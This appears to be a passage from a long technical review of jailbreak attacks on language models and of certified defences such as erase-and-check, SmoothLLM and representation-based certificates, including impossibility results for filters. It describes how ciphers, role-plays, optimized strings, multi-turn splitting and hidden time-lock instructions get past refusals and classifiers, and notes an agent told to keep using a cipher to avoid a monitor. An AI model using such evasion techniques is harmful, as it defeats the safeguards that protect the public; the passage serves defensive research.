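| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 points | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

The absolute loss is the drop in accuracy in percentage points, and the relative loss is that drop as a share of the original accuracy. Both get smaller as the models improve.

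Most of the strongest model's 7.7% mean relative loss in accuracy comes from one benchmark, on planning the steps of DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Without that benchmark, the mean loss would be about 3.5%. Judging from the published accuracies, the benchmark appears to have only 33 questions, so the 7.7% depends heavily on a small test.

Multiple-choice questions also hide some of the damage, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. On the WMDP benchmark's biology questions, which have four options, guessing would score 25%. Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%, or 47% if only accuracy above 25% counts. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort only from 2% to 3%, so the uncorrected scores understate the difference between the two models.

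Jailbreaks seem to impair reasoning more than memory. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each benchmark rewards reasoning by comparing accuracy under the best prompt with accuracy when models were asked to answer immediately. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.1 points on WMDP and by 24.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Averaged over all models, jailbroken models lost 12.0% of their accuracy on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. The researchers call this pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

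The researchers suspect that decoding a complicated disguise competes with the reasoning a question needs, but they did not test this. Jailbreaks that made the prompt longer did tend to reduce the model's performance more.

Jailbreaks caused a much larger loss of ability in a preliminary test with an AI agent, which used tools to carry out a long task. Nine jailbreaks reduced the score of a version of Opus 4.6 built not to refuse by an average of 40.0% (range 1.7% to 75.6%). At first, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor would notice. The researchers told it to keep using the cipher, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. A long task may therefore be harder to disguise than a single question, but the researchers warn that a better-adapted attack might preserve more ability.

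The study is also limited because it tested only one company's models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous requests. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat the classifiers that Anthropic now uses. However, the strongest attack got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful test prompts past those classifiers, depending on the model, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not count on jailbreaks making it less capable.

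### Why the two studies disagree

One explanation is that Nikolić and colleagues tested weaker models. Their largest model scored 82.8% on WMDP biology questions without a jailbreak, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the 2026 study. The comparison is rough because the studies asked the questions differently. The jailbreak tax may start to fall only at a level of ability that the earlier models had barely reached.

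The attacks differ too. The 2025 attacks that reduced accuracy most used a language model to rewrite the prompt, which can lose part of the question. Nikolić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model not to change the question, but that may not always have worked. If a rewrite drops a number from a sum, even the most capable model can't recover it. The 2026 attacks used fixed templates and ciphers, most of which keep the whole question in a form that a capable enough model can recover.

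The details of the second study fit this explanation. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found that success at decoding correlated with success at answering (0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The performance lost to role-play and similar disguises fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed low, while the loss from complex ciphers fell more gradually.

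### What an intact answer is worth

A jailbreak that barely reduces a model's capability is not always dangerous. Anthropic's draft severity scale compares the jailbroken model with the tools an attacker already has, rather than with the same model before the jailbreak. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Before any other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The scale also scores a jailbreak lower if an expert has to sort through the output to find what works.

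This comparison mattered in a dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the purpose of the requests survived the jailbreak, but an attacker gained little from it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier for others to check.

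At maximum thinking effort, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. An attacker with unrestricted access only to a model like Sonnet 4.5 would therefore gain from jailbreaking the stronger model, even though the jailbreak reduces its performance.

Comparable measurements of retained accuracy do not seem to be public for models after Opus 4.6. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but that doesn't show how well the model would answer if someone found one.

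### The attacked model interprets the disguise

These results show another difference between jailbreaks and evasive malware. An altered program runs on a processor and an operating system that follow fixed rules. The detector plays no part in running it, so improving the detector doesn't change which altered programs still work. A jailbreak, however, works only if the model it attacks can understand it.

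For a plain request $q$, let $K_m(q)$ be the set of prompts from which model $m$ could work out the request and give a usable answer, if it were willing. A successful jailbreak must belong to this set and must also get past the model's refusals and any guardrail. If a newer model $m'$ can understand every disguise that $m$ could, and some others as well, then

$$K_m(q) \subset K_{m'}(q).$$

An unchanged prompt in an obscure cipher can start to preserve its harmful purpose when a developer upgrades the model.

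Real models follow this pattern only approximately. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, stronger models lost the same or less on almost every jailbreak, and a few ciphers remained hard for all of them. A larger $K_m(q)$ gives the defender more prompts to worry about, but it doesn't mean that more jailbreaks succeed, since a model that understands more disguises may recognise more of them as harmful.

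Malware has no close equivalent. A packed program can hide nearly all its code, but it must carry unpacking instructions that a detector can look for, whereas a prompt in a cipher the model can already decode needs no such instructions. A processor also executes a damaged file exactly as written, which usually crashes the program, while a capable model can often recover the intended meaning of a garbled request.

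The environment can affect malware too, as when a system update stops an old program from running. But a researcher who has shown that an altered file works can usually expect it to work on similar computers a year later. The jailbreak tax, by contrast, has to be measured again for every new model. A defender might leave a cipher out of the perturbation set because Haiku 4.5 can't decode it. If Opus 4.5 can, upgrading to it leaves a gap in the set, even though the guardrail and its certificate haven't changed.

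## What do certificates against jailbreaks guarantee?

Certificates against jailbreaks cover changes that a computer can count, such as added tokens or replaced words. More recent ones cover regions of a model's internal representations. Meaning would also be a natural basis for a certificate, but nobody has defined the set of prompts that share a meaning in a way that a proof can cover. Some existing proofs also assume something about how the attack works, so their guarantees can be narrower than they first appear.

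### Erasing what the attacker added

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) start with a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

The simplest version deals with text added at the end. Let $P$ be a plain harmful request, $\alpha$ the attacker's addition and $d$ the longest addition the defender wants to withstand, in tokens. The certified set is

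$$\{P + \alpha : |\alpha| \le d\}.$$

The defender removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to the last $d$, and runs the filter on each version. If the attacker added seven tokens, the version with seven tokens removed is $P$. So if the filter flags $P$, erase-and-check also flags $P + \alpha$, whatever $\alpha$ contains. With $d = 20$, the filter runs 21 times, once on each of the 20 shortened versions and once on the whole prompt, because the attacker may have added nothing.

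The guarantee assumes only that the filter flags the plain request as harmful. The share of harmful requests with a guarantee therefore equals the filter's accuracy on plain requests. That was 92% of 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% of 120 requests with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose. Without the erasing, the DistilBERT filter missed every harmful prompt when they attacked it with optimized strings of 20 tokens.

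RS-Del's radius for malware depends on the margin of a vote. Erase-and-check has no vote, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as $d$ grows, but the number of checks increases, especially if the attacker can put the extra tokens somewhere other than the end. For an input of 40 tokens, of which up to 20 may be additions, the numbers of checks are as follows.

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check |
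|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

In the scattered case, the defender doesn't know which tokens are additions and has to try removing every possible combination of up to 20:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{20}\binom{40}{i} \approx 6.19 \times 10^{11}.$$

Kumar and colleagues tested at most six scattered tokens. With DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. They knew of no attack that scattered tokens in this way. In the simplest case, they also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90% of the attacks they generated, but it has no guarantee.

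Each extra check could block a harmless prompt. For example, removing the last two words from "How do I get rid of a body odour problem?" leaves a question that a filter might well flag. When up to 20 tokens could be removed from the end, the Llama 2 version still accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT to label shortened versions of safe prompts as safe, which reduces such mistakes but could also teach it to accept a fragment that is harmful on its own.

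Adding text to a prompt can also change the right answer, as it did for the customer who wanted the soup recipe only if it wasn't a secret. For this reason, Chen, Dong and colleagues argue in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) that a detector shouldn't withstand every 20-token addition. Erase-and-check would block such prompts anyway. Few people would mind, but it would matter more to a moderator who quotes a dangerous request and then asks why it is dangerous.

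If the defender could remove any number of tokens from anywhere, adding tokens would not help an attacker, just as additions do not help malware evade a monotone detector. But the defender would then have to block every long text that happens to contain the words of a harmful request in the right order.

The certificate doesn't cover rewrites that change the wording of the request. For example, deleting words from "Tell me how you make the house soup" can't produce "What is the recipe for the house soup?" The filter may still recognise the new wording, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The certificate also doesn't cover a role-play that keeps the request word for word if the story around it is longer than $d$.

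### SmoothLLM's vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed in *SmoothLLM* that changing a few characters in an automatically optimized attack string usually stops the attack from working. Their defence makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. A judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the safe answers.

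To calculate how well this works, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is *k-unstable*, which means that the attack succeeds if fewer than $k$ characters of the string change and fails if $k$ or more do. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the chance that a single copy blocks the attack. Under the assumption, this is just the chance that at least $k$ of the random changes fall inside the string and really alter it. The chance that the whole defence works is then

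$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this is the chance that at least five copies block the attack (a tie counts as safe):

$$\sum_{t=5}^{10}\binom{10}{t}0.8^t\,0.2^{10-t} \approx 0.994.$$

A value of 0.8 is realistic for these attacks. The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which 95 were the attack string. If SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters and it takes eight changes to break the attack, $\alpha$ is about 0.78. But if it takes 17, $\alpha$ is zero, because SmoothLLM changes only 16 characters in each copy.

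The vote makes whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy even more likely. If each copy has a 20% chance of blocking the attack, ten copies together block it 3% of the time, so a single copy would be the better defence. Attackers also benefit from retrying, because SmoothLLM makes new random changes every time. Someone who submits the same prompt 100 times against a defence that blocks it 99.4% of the time has about a 47% chance of getting through at least once.

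Certificates for malware detectors cover every altered file within some distance of an original, whereas SmoothLLM's guarantee covers all prompts that end in a $k$-unstable string. Here $k$ counts the defender's random changes, not the attacker's edits, and a larger $k$ means the attack withstands more of those changes. No one can tell from a new prompt's text whether the guarantee covers it. The answer depends on how the model responds when the characters change, which is much of what a defender wanted the proof to establish.

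In tests, SmoothLLM worked well against the attacks it was designed to stop. The best-known of these, GCG, succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended Vicuna and 51% of the time against an undefended Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. It also helped against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate halved on Vicuna and GPT-4 and fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues' proof does not cover PAIR, which doesn't rely on an added string.

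The random changes also make ordinary answers worse. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the defence used 20 copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters in each copy. The most obvious rewrite that the guarantee doesn't cover is a fluent one, such as a role-play, because a few typos leave the role-play intact.

### Allowing for attacks that survive

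Even for optimized strings, the k-unstable assumption is too neat. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks still worked after different numbers of random changes. The success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with randomly chosen characters replaced, it followed

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

They therefore call a string *(k, ε)-unstable* if, when at least $k$ of its characters change, the attack still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original rule for $k$ or more changes. The chance that one copy blocks the attack is now at least

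$$(1-\varepsilon) \times \Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ changes fall in the string}),$$

and the vote works as before.

In the paper's example, an organisation wants to block at least 95% of GCG attacks and accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The fitted curve drops below 5% at six changes, so $k = 6$. By the formula, for a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string and 24 random changes, each copy has at least a 93% chance of blocking the attack. Ten copies would block it more than 99.99% of the time, which is above the 95% target.

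That last step depends on where the 5% comes from. The definition is about one string, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimated $\varepsilon$ from success rates over many. Suppose that 95 out of 100 strings always fail after six changes and the other five always survive. The average is still 5%, but adding more copies won't stop those five strings, because they succeed on every copy. Voting only reduces the effect of random variation between copies of the same prompt, not of differences between prompts. The fitted curve levels off at 1.3%, as one would expect if a few strings always survived, although there are other possible explanations.

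The relaxed certificate is therefore only as reliable as the sample of attacks used to estimate it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence's random changes, and say that PAIR would need a higher $k$ for the same $\varepsilon$. An attacker who looked for strings that still work after typos could make the estimate wrong, even though the proof would remain valid.

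### Counting replaced tokens

A guarantee for every prompt within a certain number of token changes has to hold against the most effective attack within that limit. Chen and colleagues provide a general way to calculate such a guarantee for any detector that classifies randomly altered copies of a prompt.

RS-Del's proof covers the worst case, in which the detector flags no copy that contains a change. If the defender hides each token with probability 0.7 and the detector flags 90% of the original prompt's copies, replacing one token could lower that share to 60%. Replacing two could lower it to 39%. With a threshold of 50%, the certified radius is therefore one token.

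Chen and colleagues recognised that finding the worst case is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag of fixed capacity with items of different weights and values. Each possible copy is an item. Its weight is the chance that the original prompt produces it, and its value is the chance that the altered prompt does. The worst-case detector corresponds to the full bag with the lowest total value. They prove that nobody can get a better guarantee from the share of flagged copies alone.

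They applied the method to GPT-4o acting as a safety detector, with random tokens replaced in each copy. On a standard set of harmful requests, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for replacements and 6.41 for tokens added at the end. The guarantee covers the detector's verdict. They also describe how one might certify the safety of a model's answers, but say they may be unable to get a practical bound.

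These radii are small, but real attacks may still fail beyond them. When Chen and colleagues attacked several defences with full access to the models, most of the defences without randomness, including a perplexity filter, withstood almost none of the attacks. SmoothLLM, which is randomized, withstood 62% to 68%, and two other randomized defences withstood 80% or more. Chen and colleagues warn that the figures for randomized defences may overstate their robustness, because randomness makes successful attacks harder to find without showing that none exist. The true robustness lies somewhere in the wide gap between what the proof guarantees and what is measured under the best attack.

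In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much larger radii. Their method, certified semantic smoothing, keeps the system's instructions intact but hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt. They first train the model to recognise harmful requests from such fragments. With 70% of tokens kept, they report an average radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG and a fall in that attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%.

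The radii rest on a mistake. Let $\rho$ be the share of copies that contain none of the $r$ replaced tokens. If the user's part of the prompt has $n$ tokens and each copy keeps $k$ of them,

$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up. The published theorem says the decision is safe if $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho$, but its proof gives $p_A - p_B > 2 - 2\rho$. An example from Cheng and colleagues shows why the second condition is correct. In it, a classifier works normally until it sees a certain trigger token. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens and the attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of copies contain the trigger and the majority label changes. The published theorem would have certified the original decision, since a unanimous vote has a lead of 1 and the condition requires a lead of only more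 than 0.4.

The next table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radii each condition allows. The last two columns assume the best possible case, a unanimous vote over the 100,000 copies they used and a very long prompt.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Limit under the published condition | Limit under the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 |
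| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 |

At the recommended setting of 70%, the proof doesn't cover even one replaced token. The reported medians at 50% and 70% are also higher than the published condition allows, so there must be another error in the calculations or the tables. The low attack success rate may well be real, since it is a test result that doesn't depend on the theorem, but it isn't a guarantee.

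Cheng and colleagues say their distance includes insertions and deletions, but their proof compares prompts position by position, so even with the right condition it would cover only replacements. It would not cover a paraphrase with a different number of tokens, or a request with a single word added at the front.

### Synonyms and paraphrases

Counting replaced tokens treats every replacement alike, whether or not it keeps the meaning. An older approach lists the replacements that do. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues certified text classifiers against attackers who can swap any number of words, as long as each new word comes from a fixed list of substitutes for the old one. If $S(w_i)$ is the list for word $w_i$, including the word itself, the certified set is every combination:

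$$S(w_1) \times S(w_2) \times \dots \times S(w_n).$$

Eight words with four options each give 65,536 possible sentences. Jia and colleagues covered such sets with intervals, a technique researchers also used to certify PDF detectors. Kumar and colleagues cite later work that used smoothing over predefined synonyms.

A synonym list approximates meaning better than a radius does, but it matches words one at a time. "Home" can replace "house" and "broth" can replace "soup", but a customer who asks for "the home broth" may not mean the restaurant's house soup. The resulting set also excludes anything that changes the grammar or adds a word, so it doesn't cover role-plays, translations or ordinary rewordings.

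*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) adapts the idea to large language models, partly to defend against jailbreaks. Its method has five steps.

1. A language model ranks the words of the prompt by importance and keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The method makes many copies of the shortened prompt and replaces a random selection of words in each with synonyms.
3. It groups the copies by meaning, using numerical representations of the text, and discards all but the largest group.
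4. A language model classifies the remaining copies, and the majority label wins.
5. From the votes, the method calculates how many words of the shortened prompt an attacker could replace without changing the result.

Discarding the odd copies makes the vote more lopsided, which increases the certified radius. Replacing words from a list is much faster than filling the gaps with a language model. Wang and colleagues report better bounds with less computation than earlier certified methods.

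The proof has a gap at the second step. In earlier methods, hiding an altered word removed every trace of it, so the original and altered prompts could produce identical copies. This method instead replaces a word with one of its own synonyms. If an attacker changes "soup" to "car", the copies contain "car" or "vehicle", but never "broth". The two prompts may then have no copies in common, so the bound on how far the votes can shift no longer follows. It would follow if the method chose the replacement from the surrounding words alone, or if the attacker's word had the same list of synonyms as the original.

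The bound also includes a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that stands for how reliably the replacements preserve meaning. For two labels, the condition is

$$p - \gamma\left(1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}\right) > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $p$ is the winning label's share of the vote, $n$ the number of words, $s$ the number left unchanged in each copy and $d$ the number the attacker replaces. Take a prompt of ten words with three left unchanged and a unanimous vote. With $\gamma = 1$, the certified radius is one word. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it is seven. With $\gamma = 0.4$, it is all ten, and the certificate would cover every ten-word prompt in the language. A defender would therefore need a proof that $\gamma$ is small for every possible altered prompt, and otherwise has to set it to 1.

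Even a correct radius would apply only to the shortened prompt, while an attacker edits the full one. A single edit might change how the language model ranks the words and which ones it keeps, so one change to the full prompt could become several in the shortened one.

SemanticSmooth focuses more on meaning but offers no proof. It makes several rewritten copies of a prompt, using methods such as paraphrase, summary, translation and a change of tense, and takes a vote over the model's answers. Its name is easily confused with certified semantic smoothing, but *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) confirms that SemanticSmooth was presented without a formal claim. The evidence for it came from tests, in which it did well against GCG, PAIR and another automated attack.

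A proof would be hard because the knapsack calculation requires the probability of generating each copy from the original prompt and from the altered one. Both probabilities have simple formulas when the copies are made by deleting or replacing random tokens. But nobody has a formula for how much a language model's paraphrases of two prompts overlap, let alone a bound that holds for every prompt an attacker might write.

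Pratap and colleagues say that certification was "arithmetically achievable" with seven copies, because a unanimous vote would show, with 95% confidence, that more than half of all possible copies are safe. But that result applies only to the prompt the user typed, and a certificate must also cover other prompts.

### Testing the defences on fluent attacks

Pratap and colleagues tested several of these defences on six openly downloadable models, using 100 jailbreak prompts that were publicly known or that they wrote themselves. The prompts read like ordinary language, such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, and were long, averaging roughly 400 tokens. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts without any defence. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

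| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 62.5% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 16.0% |

On average, the defences hardly helped. Erase-and-check performed the same whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. This fits the theory, since a role-play is not a plain request with removable text at the end. None of these results contradicts a certificate, because the attacks lie outside the certified sets.

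Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe. Their main example is SmoothLLM, which raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 by 14 points. They suggest that its random typos disrupt the text patterns that trigger a refusal. This is possible, but the erase-and-check results give a reason for caution. As Kumar and colleagues designed it, erase-and-check either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it can't make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise have refused. Yet the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with this defence. Either the audit's version worked differently, or the model's answers and the automated judge vary enough between runs to produce a rise of that size. If they do vary that much, the rise on Phi-4 is weak evidence of harm, especially as it was the largest of 30 comparisons.

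None of these certificates covers conversations. Pratap and colleagues also tried attacks that split a request over four turns, against a monitor that added up evidence of harm after each one. The monitor's stopping rule is provably the fastest in a certain sense, but only if the evidence tends to rise once an attack begins, which it didn't when every message looked innocent. The attacks succeeded in 42% of conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of those. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn attack, complied with the four-turn attacks 76% of the time.

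### Proofs about internal representations

Distance between a language model's internal representations might be a better guide to meaning than distance between the texts themselves, since models tend to represent similar texts in similar ways. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) bases a certificate on this idea.

A guardrail classifier converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, called its representation. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each of three classifiers, which they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew boxes around the resulting representations and checked whether the final layer would flag every point in each box.

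This is easy to calculate exactly. If the $i$-th number can lie anywhere between $l_i$ and $u_i$, has weight $w_i$, and $b$ is a constant, the lowest possible total is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b.$$

If the score for $z_{\min}$ is above the threshold, the classifier flags the whole box. Otherwise the box has a hole, meaning a point the classifier would not flag. Kezins and colleagues found holes in all three classifiers at both thresholds they tried, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones.

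A hole isn't necessarily a real weakness. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and $b = 0$, and the two known harmful texts are at $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 4)$. Both have a total of 2, which gives a score of 0.88, so the classifier flags them. But the box around them also has a corner at $(1, 4)$, where the total is −2 and the score is 0.12. Neither known text is near that corner. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the points more closely, which would remove the hole in this example, but a box with hundreds or thousands of dimensions still contains a lot of empty space.

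Kezins and colleagues recognise this objection. To show that the holes are more than empty corners, they checked the original texts and found that each classifier scored some of them between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. Those are real failures, but anyone could find them by running the classifier on the same texts, and one such text puts a hole in any box around it.

The geometry makes the boxes even less informative. The total is a weighted sum, so over any convex region it is lowest at a corner or edge. Every corner of the smallest convex region containing all the known harmful texts is one of those texts, so the classifier misses a point in that region only if it already misses one of the known texts. A larger region adds points to check, but the method does not show that there are any harmful prompts among the added points.

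Most points in a box can't correspond to any prompt, because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length and infinitely many points. Kezins and colleagues say they cannot turn a point back into text. An attacker who learned where a hole was would still have to find a prompt that leads there, and there may not be one. Malware is similar, since many lists of features belong to no working program.

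A box without holes would be a valid certificate for every prompt whose representation falls inside it. But the defender has to run the classifier on a disguised request to find out whether it falls inside, and that already produces the score. The certificate would be useful in advance only if someone could also show that all rewrites of a certain kind stay in the box. Ordinary harmful texts often fall outside it. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts that Kezins and colleagues held back for testing.

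They also fitted smooth probability distributions to the harmful points and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would flag. At the thresholds that best separated harmful from harmless texts, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. They call these shares probabilistic certificates, but the shares describe the fitted distributions, which seem to match real harmful texts only roughly. At the same thresholds, the classifier flagged 85 of 100 real harmful texts for GPT-2, all 100 for Llama and 86 for BERT.

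The experiment used examples of toxic language, not disguised requests, so it doesn't show where jailbreaks would fall. The proof also covers only the final layer, not the much larger part of the model that converts text into a representation. Nothing limits how far paraphrasing a request can move its representation.

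## Could a certified set contain every rewrite that keeps the intent?

Existing certificates cover only a small part of the rewrites that keep a request's purpose. Better methods would cover more, but several theorems suggest that no method could cover them all. Most of these theorems concern exact or error-free coverage, so they are less restrictive than they seem for a defender who can tolerate some mistakes.

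### Why no program can recognise every virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can examine other programs and always tell which ones are viruses, meaning programs that copy themselves into other programs. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the answer is "not a virus". The detector would be wrong about this program, because the program spreads if the detector calls it harmless and does nothing if the detector calls it a virus.

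Cohen used the same argument on whether two versions of a virus are equivalent, which is closer to the question about certified sets. Each version can run any proposed equivalence test on the pair, then behave differently from the other if the test returns "equivalent" and identically if it returns "different", so the test is wrong either way. No algorithm can therefore pick out exactly the altered versions of a program that behave like the original.

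Rice's theorem generalises this point. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, so checking whether a file contains a certain string is still easy.

These results apply to detectors that always answer and are never wrong. Cohen himself suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses. A detector also avoids the contradiction if it may answer "don't know" or if it allows only programs on an approved list, although such a list can't help with new software.

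A certificate doesn't need exact coverage either, because the certified set $N(x)$ only has to contain $T(x)$, the altered versions that still work. The set of all files contains $T(x)$, but it also contains the harmless programs people want to run. Undecidability doesn't settle whether a smaller set could contain every working version of a malicious program and exclude those harmless programs. Monotone and semantics-based detectors are attempts at such a set, limited to certain kinds of change.

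Others have looked for easier problems. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, replace virus detection with a form of risk assessment that an algorithm can decide for a large class of program behaviours. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes more generally that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that researchers should redefine the problem.

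One such redefinition is to look only for known viruses of limited length. Spinellis proved that this is decidable but NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to do it in polynomial time. The proof describes a virus that carries a logical formula. Each new copy tries another combination of truth values and records whether any combination so far has satisfied the formula. A scanner that could always tell a genuine descendant from a fake would also determine whether the formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

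Spinellis then points out that a scanner could flag every file that contains the virus's copying code, whatever the file's record shows. Detecting this slightly larger set is easy and takes time proportional to the file's length, while detecting only the original virus's descendants is hard. Some of the flagged files could never have descended from the original virus, so they are false positives by the strict definition, but most people would want them blocked anyway because they contain the same copying code.

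### Do the same limits apply to prompts?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to language models, whose prompts and replies can contain programs. Rice's theorem applies to a filter that has to judge those programs by what they would do. But many harmful requests contain no program, and the theorem applies only to exactly defined properties of behaviour, while "harmful intent" has no exact definition.

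They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle text of limited length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens. A table with the right verdict for each prompt exists mathematically, so the problem is decidable, but nobody could write it out.

Their second theorem covers replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation of text that a user describes, and that a filter must block a disguised reply whenever the user can undo the disguise. The filter has no information about which disguises the user can undo. Some code turns a forbidden reply, such as the recipe for the restaurant's house soup, into a permitted one, such as "The kitchen closes at ten". The user might know that code, so the filter has to block the permitted reply too.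 The same reasoning applies to every other reply, so the filter blocks either everything or nothing.

The weak step is treating a code the user *might* know as one the user does know. A model also has to learn the code, usually from the prompt, where a filter that reads the prompt and reply together can see the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover such filters, which include the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They still expect undecidability to be a problem for these filters, because a prompt can contain a program whose result nobody knows without running it. A cautious filter could block any prompt that asks for a transformation it can't follow, but it would also refuse some honest programmers.

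*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to establish a limit that is harder to avoid. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a known amount of computation to open. The paper proves that some language models could follow harmful instructions hidden in such puzzles, while no filter that runs much faster than the model could tell the prompts from innocent ones. The theorem holds for prompts of limited length and also applies to imperfect filters.

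A certified set that contained every rewrite that keeps the intent would therefore also contain innocent prompts. If a fast filter blocked 99% of the prompts with hidden instructions, it would also have to block about 99% of the innocent prompts that look like them. Otherwise, the filter could be used to distinguish the two groups, which the theorem rules out.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the filter uses much less compute than the model, which is true of most guardrails because a filter that used as much would double the running cost. The second is that the model is built to solve these puzzles and follow the instructions it finds inside. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may be contrived, but they point to a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that also once looked contrived, and that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The theorem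 shows that no general proof can guarantee a low-compute external filter for every possible model, but it doesn't show that any existing model behaves this way.

A similar result has been proved for filters that read replies, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. The proof uses a definition of harm chosen to suit the model, and assumes that nobody can consult that definition directly. That assumption would be odd for bomb-making instructions, which an expert can recognise. It is more natural for the paper's example of a complicated business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain customers.

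### Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

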